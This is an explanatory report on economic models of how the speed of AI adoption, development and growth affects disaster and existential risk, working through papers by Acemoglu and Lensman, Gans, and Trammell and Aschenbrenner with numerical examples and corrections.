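# Whether faster AI adoption raises or lowers catastrophic risk in economic models

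## What "faster" and "risk" mean in these models

Economists have built a few models in which a society gains from artificial intelligence, may suffer a disaster because of it, and must choose how fast to proceed. Their conclusions differ. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that adoption should start slowly and speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) responds that there is generally a case for speed if harm shows only when people use the technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider a much longer period and argue that the pace of technological progress that minimises long-run risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

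These results contradict one another less than they seem to, because the three papers measure different risks and consider speeding up different things. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a disaster that society survives and can learn from, in which AI turns out to have harmful uses and whoever can go back to the old technology does so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, which leaves no chance to learn from it afterwards.

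### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, h, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, R, and the probability of getting through that period without a catastrophe is exp(-R).

Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a year for 50 years. The cumulative risk R is then 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, the chance of survival is exp(-0.25), or 77.9%, and the chance of catastrophe is 22.1%. This is below 25% because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, and R also counts later hazard in cases where it has already happened. The gap hardly matters for small risks but does for large ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, notes that a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.386.

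Over an unlimited future, any constant hazard, however small, adds up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Long-run survival requires a hazard that falls towards zero fast enough. If the 0.5% in the example halved every 50 years, R would level off at about 0.36 and civilisation would have a 70% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. A hazard that shrinks in proportion to one over the elapsed time falls too slowly, and still adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier and fuller version of the paper, therefore treat survival as possible only if the world is on course to grow ever safer.

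Hazards can be compared only over the same unit of time. In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard from all human-made causes at roughly 0.1% a year. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75% over an 18-month burst of very rapid progress. That averages 7.7% a month, about 900 times the simulation's hazard when both are expressed per month. The first number is calibrated to a figure from the climate literature and the second is a judgment. Neither is a statistical estimate, which weakens any conclusion about speed that relies on either one.

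### Four questions about speed

"Does going faster raise the risk?" can mean at least four things:

- Does speed raise this year's hazard?
- Does it raise the chance that the catastrophe ever happens?
- Does it raise the damage if the catastrophe happens?
- Does it lower expected welfare, once the benefits count too?

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. On the slow path, society faces a hazard of 0.5% a year for 50 years, until better technology ends the danger. On the fast path, that technology arrives in 25 years, but the faster pace raises the hazard to 0.8% a year until then.

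The fast path's hazard this year is more than 50% higher than the slow path's, but its overall chance of catastrophe is lower, at 18.1% (R = 0.20) against 22.1%. The fast path halves the time of exposure, so it is safer overall as long as its hazard is less than double the slow path's. If its hazard were 1% a year, the two paths would tie, and at 1.2% the fast path would be worse, with a 25.9% chance of catastrophe.

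For the third question, suppose the event is a disaster that society survives. The damage equals ten years of output if the whole economy uses AI, and proportionately less otherwise. If 30% of the economy uses AI when disaster strikes on the slow path, and 60% on the fast path, the damage is three years of output on the slow path and six on the fast one. Faster adoption therefore makes the disaster less likely but raises the expected loss. The answer to the fourth question then depends on the benefits, which the table lists as four years of output for the slow path and five for the fast one, ignoring discounting and assuming that the benefits arrive whether or not the disaster does.

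| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard this year | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Chance that it ever happens | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| Damage if it happens (years of output) | 3 | 6 |
| Expected damage | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| Benefits of AI | 4 | 5 |
| Expected welfare | 3.34 | 3.91 |

Here the fast path yields higher welfare than the slow one. If its benefits were 4.3 instead of 5, it would yield lower welfare, even though none of the risk figures would change.

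After 25 years, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is 18.1% on the fast path, where it stops rising, and 11.8% on the slow path. The slow path does not become the riskier of the two until year 40. People can therefore correctly rank the two paths in opposite order, depending on whether they care about the next generation or all future generations. In the extreme case, where the hazard never dies away, catastrophe is certain on every path and the paths differ only in how long it takes. A permanent hazard of 0.05% a year means an average wait of 2,000 years, and one of 0.5% a wait of 200. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

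The three papers address different questions from the list. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the arrival of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors use AI. Their illustration starts from a 20% probability that a disaster lies ahead, and the speed of adoption does not change that probability. Adoption affects how much damage the disaster does, and therefore welfare. Gans likewise treats the harmfulness of AI as fixed but unknown, and adoption determines how much harm society suffers and how soon it learns how harmful AI is. Neither paper shows that speed raises or lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do address that probability. Their central claim is that, as in the example, acceleration may raise the hazard in the short run and still reduce the chance that the catastrophe ever comes.

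### Adoption, development and growth

"Faster AI" is just as ambiguous, since it can refer to faster adoption, development or general economic growth. Adoption is the share of the economy's sectors or tasks that use AI. Development is improvement in what AI can do. General economic growth is the rise in output from all sources, including AI. The three often move together, but they don't have to. For example, firms can spend ten years installing existing models even if no lab trains a better one. A lab can also train a much stronger model without releasing it.

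In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner decides which sectors switch from an old technology to a new one but cannot change how fast the new technology improves. Their most surprising result depends on this distinction between adoption and development. If damages are large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster development calls for slower adoption, except perhaps during an initial period.

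Gans also models faster adoption, representing adoption as a number between zero and one for the scale or scope of use and holding capability constant. Yet his starting point is the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the *training* of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Gans describes the letter as a call to pause adoption, which is a stretch, because firms could still have adopted GPT-4 during a halt to training.

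Trammell and Aschenbrenner model acceleration as passing through the same sequence of technology levels in less time. All technology speeds up together, vaccines as well as engineered pathogens, and detection as well as attack. Their general result depends heavily on this restriction. In one of their own examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves only with calendar time, and acceleration cuts the chance of long-run survival to zero. The general result is therefore weak evidence about a policy that would speed up only AI.

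These models measure "faster" against different baselines. When Gans writes that learning "accelerates" adoption, the comparison is with a planner who cannot learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman call private adoption too fast compared with what is best for society. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a sped-up technology path with the same path at its original pace. None of these baselines is the speed at which AI is spreading today, so "accelerate" in a theorem does not by itself mean "go faster than now".

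### Who chooses, and how much the future counts

Most results in this literature describe the choice of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts every benefit and harm to everyone. The planner's choice is the social optimum. An equilibrium is an outcome in which each firm or state pursues its own interest and none wants to change course, given what the others do.

The two differ when there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person deciding. Suppose a social media platform gains 3 from an AI tool that does 5 worth of harm, of which only 1 falls on the platform. The platform adopts the tool and is 2 better off, while society as a whole is 2 worse off. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which is disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms that carry it. Firms in their model bear only part of the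 damage they cause, so equilibrium adoption tends to be too fast. The models of Gans and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner contain no competing firms. A government can use them to choose a target, but they are much less useful for judging whether the market is currently above or below it.

The optimal path is not necessarily the safest, because a planner will accept some danger in return for enough consumption, particularly a planner who gives little weight to the distant future. In the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, civilisation has only about a 65% chance of surviving from the present onward on the planner's optimal path.

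The weight given to the future depends on discounting, which means counting a gain or loss for less the later it comes. At 4% a year, the rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a loss of 100 fifty years from now counts as 13.5 today. At 2%, the rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it counts as 36.8. Cumulative risk is not discounted, so a catastrophe in the year 2500 adds as much to R as one next year.

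That difference alone can change which path the planner prefers. Suppose the event in the earlier example of slow and fast paths is now existential, and each year that civilisation survives is worth one unit on either path. At a discount rate of 4%, the slow path is worth 22.5 and the fast path 22.1, so the planner prefers the slow path. At 1%, the slow path is worth 82.4 and the fast path 83.9, so the planner prefers the fast path. The hazards are the same in both calculations, and the fast path has the lower chance of eventual catastrophe in both.

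### The proposals of 2026

People close to the industry now propose to set the pace of AI deliberately. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a set of options for slowing the leading American laboratories. One is a cap on the existential risk that each company may incur, with 1% a month as the example. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Gan summarises the argument, slower gains in capability could buy a year or two for testing models, understanding what happens inside them and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. A hazard of 1% a month means an 11.3% chance of catastrophe over a year and 25.9% over thirty months. Since the cap applies to each company, three companies at the limit would together run a risk of about 30% in a year, if their hazards simply add. Both proposals are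 about development rather than adoption. Another of the AI Futures Project's options would halt improvements at the frontier and turn all of a laboratory's computing power over to its customers, which would probably make adoption faster. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption therefore does not support that pause, nor does Gans's case for rapid adoption count against it.

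## Adopting while the danger is unknown and hard to reverse

The argument for gradual adoption assumes that nobody yet knows whether the technology will prove harmful, and that some adopters will be unable to give it up later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*) model how fast society should adopt a technology when both conditions hold. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove once pupils and teachers rely on them, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

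### The set-up

The economy consists of a continuum of sectors, so many that each is negligible. All contribute to the same final good, and each uses either an old technology of quality O or a new one of quality N. A sector produces O a year with the old technology and αN with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector. O grows at an annual rate gO, and N grows at a higher rate gN. The planner is risk-neutral, caring only about expected output minus expected damage, and discounts the future at a rate ρ.

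In this model, a disaster is the discovery that the new technology has many harmful uses. From then on, every sector still using it causes damage of D × N a year, where D differs between sectors. Damage rises with N because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. When the disaster happens, each sector using the new technology has probability η of being unable to switch back. The others return to the old technology at once and cause no damage. The model therefore counts only the harm that continues after the discovery. A disaster that did all its harm at once would affect every sector using the technology, including those that could switch back afterwards.

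Society begins with a belief μ that a disaster lies ahead. If one does, it arrives at a rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the speed at which the belief falls (equation 1 in the paper):

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. Of 100 possible worlds, 20 are heading for disaster and 80 are safe. After 20 years, the disaster has struck in about 12.6 of the 20. If society has seen no disaster by then, it is in one of the 7.4 dangerous worlds that remain or one of the 80 safe ones, so the belief μ has fallen to 7.4/87.4, or 8.4%. After 40 years without a disaster, it is 3.3%. The belief falls at this speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

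### When a sector should switch

Until a disaster comes, any sector can go back to the old technology at no cost. The planner can therefore decide afresh each year, setting the gain from one more year of the new technology against the loss that a disaster in that year would bring. A sector should use the new technology if (equation 7, slightly rearranged)

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (D − α)N/(ρ − gN)]

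The left side is the extra output. On the right, μλ is the hazard of a disaster and η is the chance that the sector cannot return to the old technology. The bracket is what such a sector permanently loses, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. Both losses grow over time, and dividing them by the discount rate minus the growth rate gives their present value.

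The paper's parameters are ρ = 4%, gO = 2%, gN = 2.6%, η = 0.5 and α = 1. If the old and new technologies started equal, the new one is about 20% better by year 30, so with O set to 1, a sector gains 0.197 a year by using it. The chance that a disaster comes in that year and traps the sector is 0.13%. If D = 2, the permanent loss would be 50 + 85.5 = 135.5, which makes the expected loss 0.179. This is less than the gain, so the sector should switch. If D = 3, the expected loss is 0.292, so the sector should wait.

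Solving the condition for the value of D at which a sector is indifferent gives the damage threshold L (equation 8):

L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − O/N)/(μλη) − (O/N)/(ρ − gO)]

A sector should use the new technology if the damage it could cause there (D) is below a threshold (L). As years pass without a disaster, the estimated probability of one (μ) falls, and the new technology's productivity (N) rises further above the old one's (O). Both changes raise the threshold, so optimal adoption is gradual, starting with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest and ending with those where it is largest.

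These results depend on irreversibility. If η were zero, the right side of the adoption condition would vanish, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better. Gans obtains the same result in a two-period model, where the prospect of learning from evidence that arrives regardless of adoption slows adoption only if adopters cannot go back. Economists have called this idea quasi-option value since the 1970s. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the information arrives whether or not a sector adopts, and waiting keeps the sector able to act on it.

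The planner is risk-neutral, so this precautionary motive does not depend on any dislike of risk. Risk neutrality also makes the argument simpler than the general case. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich agree that irreversibility favours precaution, but they consider the economic basis for a general precautionary rule weak because other motives interfere. One is the wish to pass on more wealth to a future that looks more uncertain, which could be a reason to adopt a productive technology sooner.

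### The adoption curve

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with two growth rates for the new technology, 2.6% and 3.8%, against 2% for the old one. They take the differences of 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points from a 2023 McKinsey forecast of what AI and other automation might add to American growth. The two technologies start with equal quality. Damages are spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses.

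Full adoption then takes about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 years at 3.8%. The paper shows the paths only as a graph, so I calculated the points below from equation 8.

| Year without disaster | Belief that one is coming | Optimal adoption, 2.6% growth | Optimal adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
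| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

At 2.6%, the first sectors should adopt around year 18 and the last around year 43. At 3.8%, adoption should start around year 9 and finish in year 59. Adoption is further along at 3.8% than at 2.6% until about year 22, and less far along after that.

Both curves are convex, rising slowly at first and then ever faster, because expected damage is proportional to μ and the threshold therefore depends on 1/μ. At 2.6% growth, adoption rises by 26 percentage points as the belief falls from 8.4% to 5.3%, then by 49 points during the smaller fall from 5.3% to 3.3%. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the threshold accelerates whenever the new technology's growth advantage is below a certain limit, and that this limit rises without bound over time. With their parameters, the limit starts at about 6.4 percentage points (own arithmetic), far above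 the growth advantage in either case. Their free 2023 working paper has the condition for acceleration the wrong way round.

The convex shape of adoption is less robust than its gradual pace, because it comes from sectors differing in how much harm they do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, also consider sectors that do equal harm but gain different amounts from the technology. In that version, adoption is concave, meaning it slows as it spreads, when both technologies grow at the same rate and the belief is already low.

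The expected wait for a disaster, the chance of being unable to go back and the range of damages are assumptions without data behind them, so the 40-year figure is not an estimate. It also depends a good deal on the assumption that the old and new technologies start at equal quality. At 2.6% growth, the new technology is only 6% better than the old one after ten years, so the planner gives up little by waiting. If it started 20% better, optimal adoption in year 20 would be 30% instead of 3%, and adoption would be complete by about year 35.

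### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

The table shows that from year 22 until full adoption, society should adopt the faster-improving technology more slowly, which is the paper's most surprising result.

In the sector with D = 2, faster growth raises the possible loss from switching by a larger factor than the gain. At 3.8% growth, the new technology is 72% better than the old one by year 30, and the sector's annual gain is 0.716, or 3.6 times the gain at 2.6% growth. But the permanent loss if the sector cannot switch back is 908, or 6.7 times the loss of 135.5 at 2.6%. The expected loss is 1.20, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. At 2.6% growth, it should have switched.

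The loss grows so much because damage rises with the technology's quality. If net damage grows at 3.8% a year and the planner discounts at 4%, the two rates nearly cancel, and each unit of initial net damage has a present value of 500. At 2.6% growth, it has a present value of 71. For the same reason, society forgoes only a small share of a fast-growing technology's value by starting a few years late, since most of that value lies far in the future.

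Faster growth also has an effect in the other direction, since it opens the quality gap sooner and makes early adoption more attractive. Proposition 2 shows that faster growth may raise adoption for an initial period but lowers it after some date, and that optimal adoption falls to zero as gN approaches the discount rate. The 3.8% case is very close to that point, so it is sensitive to the discount rate. Growth above 4% is outside the model because the discounted benefits would be infinite. McKinsey's forecast runs up to an extra 3.6 points of growth, so the illustration cannot cover more than half of the range from which Acemoglu and Lensman took their numbers.

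The result reverses when damages are small (D below α, Proposition 4), because a sector that cannot go back still produces more than it destroys. With D = 0.5, its net output is half of N, so it does worse than the old technology only until N reaches twice O. This takes about 116 years at 2.6% growth but only 39 years at 3.8%. Faster growth shortens this period and so favours earlier adoption. Some delay is still optimal, and if society is unsure how bad the damage would be, any chance that it is large lengthens the delay, even if the expected damage is small.

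The result also reverses when damage does not grow with the technology's quality. In their appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman hold each sector's damage at its initial level and find that faster growth always speeds up optimal adoption. Adoption is also much faster overall. At 2.6% growth, I calculate from the appendix's formula that about 90% of sectors should have switched by year 20, compared with 3% in the main model.

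So faster progress calls for slower adoption only if damages are larger than a sector's output and also grow with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the second condition by arguing that many of the dangers people expect from AI grow as models improve. That is convincing for disinformation and cyberattacks, but less so for mass unemployment, which they also list, because a sector can't lose more jobs than it has.

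### Firms that bear only part of the damage

A firm applies the same adoption condition as the planner but counts only the damage that falls on itself, P, which is at most D. The firm therefore switches when P is below L, even if D is still above L and the planner would wait.

For their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage a firm bears, P, is the square root of the full damage, D, so a firm in a sector with damage of 4 bears 2. The following figures are this report's own calculations from the same formula. At 2.6% growth, firms reach 92% adoption by year 30, when the optimum is 29%, and 100% by about year 31 instead of year 43. At 3.8% growth, they reach 37% by year 30, when the optimum is 14%, and 100% around year 40 instead of year 59. The size of these gaps depends on the square-root relationship, which nobody has measured, but firms adopt too quickly in this model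 whenever they bear less than the full damage.

Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose a social media platform would do damage of 4.5 but bear only 1.1 of it, while an accounting firm would do damage of 1.5 and bear 1.4. At 2.6% growth, the platform adopts AI around year 20 and the accounting firm around year 23. The planner would have the accounting firm adopt first, around year 24, and the platform around year 41. A regulator who watched only the total share of sectors using AI could miss this problem, and a uniform tax would delay both firms without changing their order.

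### Adoption changes the damage, not the chance of disaster

With the paper's parameters, the chance of a disaster within 40 years is 17.3%, whether every sector adopts on the first day or none ever does.

At 2.6% growth, the hazard of a disaster in year 30 is 0.26% on both the planner's path and the path that firms choose, but the annual damage from a disaster that year is 5.7 times as large on the firms' path. On the planner's path, about 15% of sectors cannot reverse their adoption, and they are the less harmful ones. On the firms' path, 46% cannot, including many of the more harmful ones. The paper does not show that slow adoption makes a disaster less likely, although readers can easily take "adoption should be gradual because of disaster risk" to mean that.

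Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that the disaster does not depend on adoption. They also consider this reasonable, because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread. In their conclusion, they concede that early adoption may increase the risk, or may help society learn about misuse and about safe use in particular sectors. The planner should be more cautious than the model implies if adoption increases the risk, but some early experiments in a few sectors may be worthwhile if they help society learn about the danger.

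They also concede that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. They note that the model leaves out market structure and rules on matters such as privacy, on which many misuses depend, and that risk aversion and the exact form of the damage can strongly affect the trade-off between growth and disaster. Finally, they acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values of the few parameters that determine the optimal path. This uncertainty weakens the model's numerical results more than its logic. Irreversible harm of unknown probability is a reason for caution at any parameter values, but the justified delay could be two years or forty, depending on those values.

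### Cowen's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the working paper in a short July 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He welcomed it for laying out which assumptions a case for slowing AI might need, then listed considerations that strengthen the case for speed.

Early adoption, especially if selective, may help society to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman grant this, but it weakens their conclusion less than it may appear to, because selective early use is compatible with a gradual path that starts in the least harmful sectors. Learning also may not need full release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the social optimum. A sandbox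 helps only with harms that a limited trial can reveal, so Cowen's point still holds for harms that appear only at scale.

Cowen also pointed to rival nations with "less aligned" values and less reliable safety procedures. Advocates of AI safety answer, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, that a country worried about a harmful use such as mass surveillance should outlaw it at home instead of adopting it first. This answer addresses uses that are bad in themselves, but not the risk that a rival gains a military or economic lead. Gan offers a partial reply to that risk: if a rival would need about a year to catch up after the leader stops advancing, the leader can delay for about a year. That allows some caution, but far less than the decades in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration.

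A better reply is that, in their model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so a country could keep its laboratories at the frontier while its schools and banks waited. But laboratories need revenue from customers, so slow adoption might well slow development too, and the model leaves out this link.

His remaining worry was that a central regulator might make the technology riskier, for example by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Rules on adoption partly address this worry because they apply to users. A bank that is barred from using AI to approve loans can't legally use an open-source model to do it either. But such rules do little about criminals, and they still require a regulator to know which uses are harmful.

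In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) derive a policy that requires the regulator to know less. In their model, a firm learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and cannot reverse any expansion. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows does no harm, because it keeps the option of stopping later. But the regulator can always see how far the firm has expanded and can enforce the cap, so Cowen's objection still holds for development that moves out of sight.

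The paper's main limitation is that it assumes the risk of serious damage from AI rather than deriving it. He closed by writing that the goal should be a model in which this risk arises within a decentralised system, though he did not expect a first paper to do that.

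## Whether harm is discovered by waiting or by use

Gans drops Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. With learning from use, some harms appear only when people use a technology, so pausing adoption also delays their discovery. The alternative is lab learning, in which tests or the passage of time reveal harm regardless of the level of adoption.

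Gans doubts that a laboratory can reveal how people will change their behaviour. Generative AI makes schoolwork harder to assess and may demotivate students, but in the longer term it offers personalised teaching. A trial that measured only the early effects could hold back a technology that does no harm on balance. Conversely, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have wider effects on behaviour after release.

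### A model with two periods

A planner chooses how much of the economy uses AI in each of two periods, x1 and x2, both between zero and one. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage D, which is larger than b, so nobody should use AI they know to be harmful. The planner starts with a belief μ that AI is harmful, and discounts second-period gains and losses by a factor B.

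If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals x1. Use in half the economy gives a 50% chance of a warning, and use everywhere makes a warning certain. Harmless AI never causes a false alarm. After partial adoption, silence is therefore good news but not proof, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

μ(1 − x1) / [μ(1 − x1) + 1 − μ]

With μ at 40% and half the economy using AI, a period of silence lowers the belief to 25%.

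The examples below use b = 1, D = 3 and B = 0.9. A planner who could not learn anything would adopt AI whenever b exceeds μD, which here means whenever the belief μ is below one third. Gans calls a planner below that threshold optimistic and one above it pessimistic.

### When adoption can be undone

If society can drop AI after a warning, harmful AI does no further damage once it is discovered. Provided that silence would persuade the planner to adopt everywhere in the second period, the expected value of first-period adoption is

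x1(b − μD) + B[(1 − μx1)b − μ(1 − x1)D]

The first term is the net benefit in the first period. In the square brackets, 1 − μx1 is the probability of silence, and μ(1 − x1)D is the expected damage from harmful AI that went undetected.

An optimistic planner would adopt AI everywhere at once even without any prospect of learning. That prospect changes the decision of a moderately pessimistic planner, who puts the probability of harm, μ, at 40%. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. In the 60% of cases where it is not, society keeps it and gains 1 in the second period. This possible gain is worth 0.54 today, so full adoption is worth 0.34 overall, compared with zero for staying out.

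In general, full adoption pays if b − μD + B(1 − μ)b is positive, which means that

μ < (1 + B)b / (D + Bb)

The cut-off in the example is about 0.49, using the plus sign in the denominator that follows from a condition a few lines earlier in Gans's proof. The January 2024 conference version prints a minus sign instead, which would raise the cut-off to 0.905. A planner who was 90% sure that AI was harmful would then adopt it everywhere, at an expected loss of 1.61. The sign is worth checking before quoting the cut-off from the article Gans published in 2025.

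Small trials do badly in this version of the model. At μ = 40%, letting a tenth of the economy use AI results in a loss of 0.02, and observing no harm lowers μ only to 37.5%, which is still too high to justify wider adoption. The planner should therefore adopt AI everywhere or nowhere.

### When adoption cannot be undone

Now suppose that x2 can't be lower than x1. After a warning, the part of the economy that already uses AI continues to do so, at a net loss of D − b per unit. The expected value becomes

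(x1 + B)(b − μD) + Bμ(D − b)x1(1 − x1)

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero without adoption, because the planner learns nothing, and zero with full adoption, because no decision remains for the information to improve. It is highest when half the economy uses AI. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best partial rate:

x1 = 1/2 + (b − μD) / [2Bμ(D − b)]

The planner should adopt about 78% when μ is 25% and about 46% when μ is 35%. When μ is below about 21%, the formula gives more than 100%, so the planner should adopt everywhere at once.

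A pessimistic planner must also compare the best partial rate with not adopting at all. At a belief of 35%, partial adoption is worth 0.09. Its value falls to zero at a belief of about 37.5%, where the optimal rate drops abruptly from about 41% to zero.

The conference version has errors here too. Its formula for the partial rate gives 114% at μ = 25%, although under its own proposition adoption should be partial at that belief. It also continues adoption up to a belief of 42.4%, where the planner would expect to lose about 0.17. It sets that limit at the point where an absence of observed harm stops being persuasive, without comparing adoption with not adopting at all. Neither error changes the direction of Gans's results.

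### Learning in a laboratory

Under lab learning, a test exposes harmful AI with a fixed probability q, whatever the level of adoption. If adoption is reversible, using AI today neither improves the test nor limits how the planner can respond to the result. The planner therefore adopts in the first period if μ is below one third, the same rule as without a test.

If adoption is irreversible, early adopters can't act on a bad result. The planner should adopt at once only if

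μ < b / [D + Bq(D − b)]

If the test catches 80% of harmful AI, this cut-off is about 22.5%. At μ = 25%, waiting for the result is worth 0.585 and adopting immediately is worth 0.475. Even an optimistic planner should therefore wait, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

Gans summarises how each kind of learning affects first-period adoption:

| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
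|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Accelerates | Delays if optimistic, accelerates if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No effect | Delays if optimistic, no effect if pessimistic |

"Accelerates" means that learning raises the return to slightly more adoption. Adoption itself may not change, because the planner may already be adopting everywhere or may still prefer not to adopt. With a laboratory test that catches 80% of harmful AI, the optimal first-period adoption rates in the example are as follows.

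| Belief that AI is harmful | No learning | Use, reversible | Use, irreversible | Lab, reversible | Lab, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning from use raises adoption only for a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good but is not too sure of it. If adoption is reversible, this means a planner who puts the probability that AI is harmful between 33% and 49%. If adoption is irreversible, the range narrows to between 33% and 37.5%, which gives very little support to a general policy of faster adoption.

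The two-period horizon understates the upper limit when adoption is reversible. If the second period repeated forever at the same discount factor, the gain from discovering that AI is safe would be ten times as large, and the limit would rise from 49% to 83%. The limit for irreversible adoption would rise only from 37.5% to about 40% if all the learning still took place in the first period. Gans suggests that, with more rounds of observation, even a pessimistic planner might start with a low level of irreversible adoption and expand it as confidence grew. This path would be gradual, much like Acemoglu and Lensman's, but would start earlier.

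### How much use it takes to learn

Much of the case for speed depends on Gans's assumption that the chance of a warning rises in proportion to adoption. Suppose instead that using AI in a tenth of the economy would expose harmful AI 80% of the time. At μ = 40%, this small trial is better than either adopting everywhere or waiting. If adoption is reversible, the trial is worth 0.376, compared with 0.34 from adopting everywhere. If adoption is irreversible, the trial is still worth 0.32, whereas under Gans's assumption the planner would stay out.

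Gans recommends something close to this in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a commentary for a general audience. He calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and for institutions that make adoption easier to reverse. That advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the reversible case of his model, where small experiments are the worst choice. It depends on harms appearing early. A trial in a few hospitals might expose a faulty diagnostic tool, but a trial in a few firms would reveal little about mass unemployment, because displaced workers could still find jobs elsewhere.

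The quality of laboratory tests matters just as much. At μ = 40%, waiting for a test is better than adopting everywhere at once if the test catches more than about 72% of harmful AI, even when adoption is fully reversible. A test that catches less than 25% is worthless to this planner, because a clean result would not change the decision. Gans does not rank the two ways of learning and expects the comparison to be subtle. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of his work, argues that the case for a pause depends on learning something during it. A proposal to wait should therefore name the tests that the extra time would allow.

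Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that time and use can also be complements. Some side effects may appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough, so neither a long, small trial nor a brief, large one would reveal them. Later evidence can also change how people interpret earlier results from smaller-scale use. In such cases it makes sense to expand and then pause, an option that Gans's two-period model leaves out.

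A delay may even prolong ignorance if each firm is waiting for its rivals to experiment. *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) finds that the best policy in that situation is to publish bad news at once and delay good news.

Gans also considers spending that makes harm less damaging, such as tools against misinformation or a time-stamped archive that would expose faked historical records. Discovering a less damaging harm is worth less, so he treats such spending as a substitute for learning from use and infers that it lowers adoption. His own model implies that it raises adoption overall. At μ = 40% with reversible adoption, cutting D from 3 to 2 halves the benefit of learning, but it raises the total value of full adoption from 0.34 to 0.74 because the first period now brings an expected gain instead of a loss.

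### Warnings before a catastrophe

Gans writes mainly about ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he compares with the harms of earlier information technology. He notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern artificial general intelligence, a possible future system with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than the prediction tools that firms were adopting when he wrote. His argument is strong for ordinary harms, because society survives the damage, can see what caused it and can respond.

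The argument that use reveals harm extends to catastrophe only if a warning arrives before the large harm, resembles it closely enough to be informative, and leaves time to act. All three conditions hold in Gans's model, because damage in the first period is of the same kind as damage in the second, and the planner can stop further adoption as soon as a warning appears. The model does not apply to extinction, because no second period follows it.

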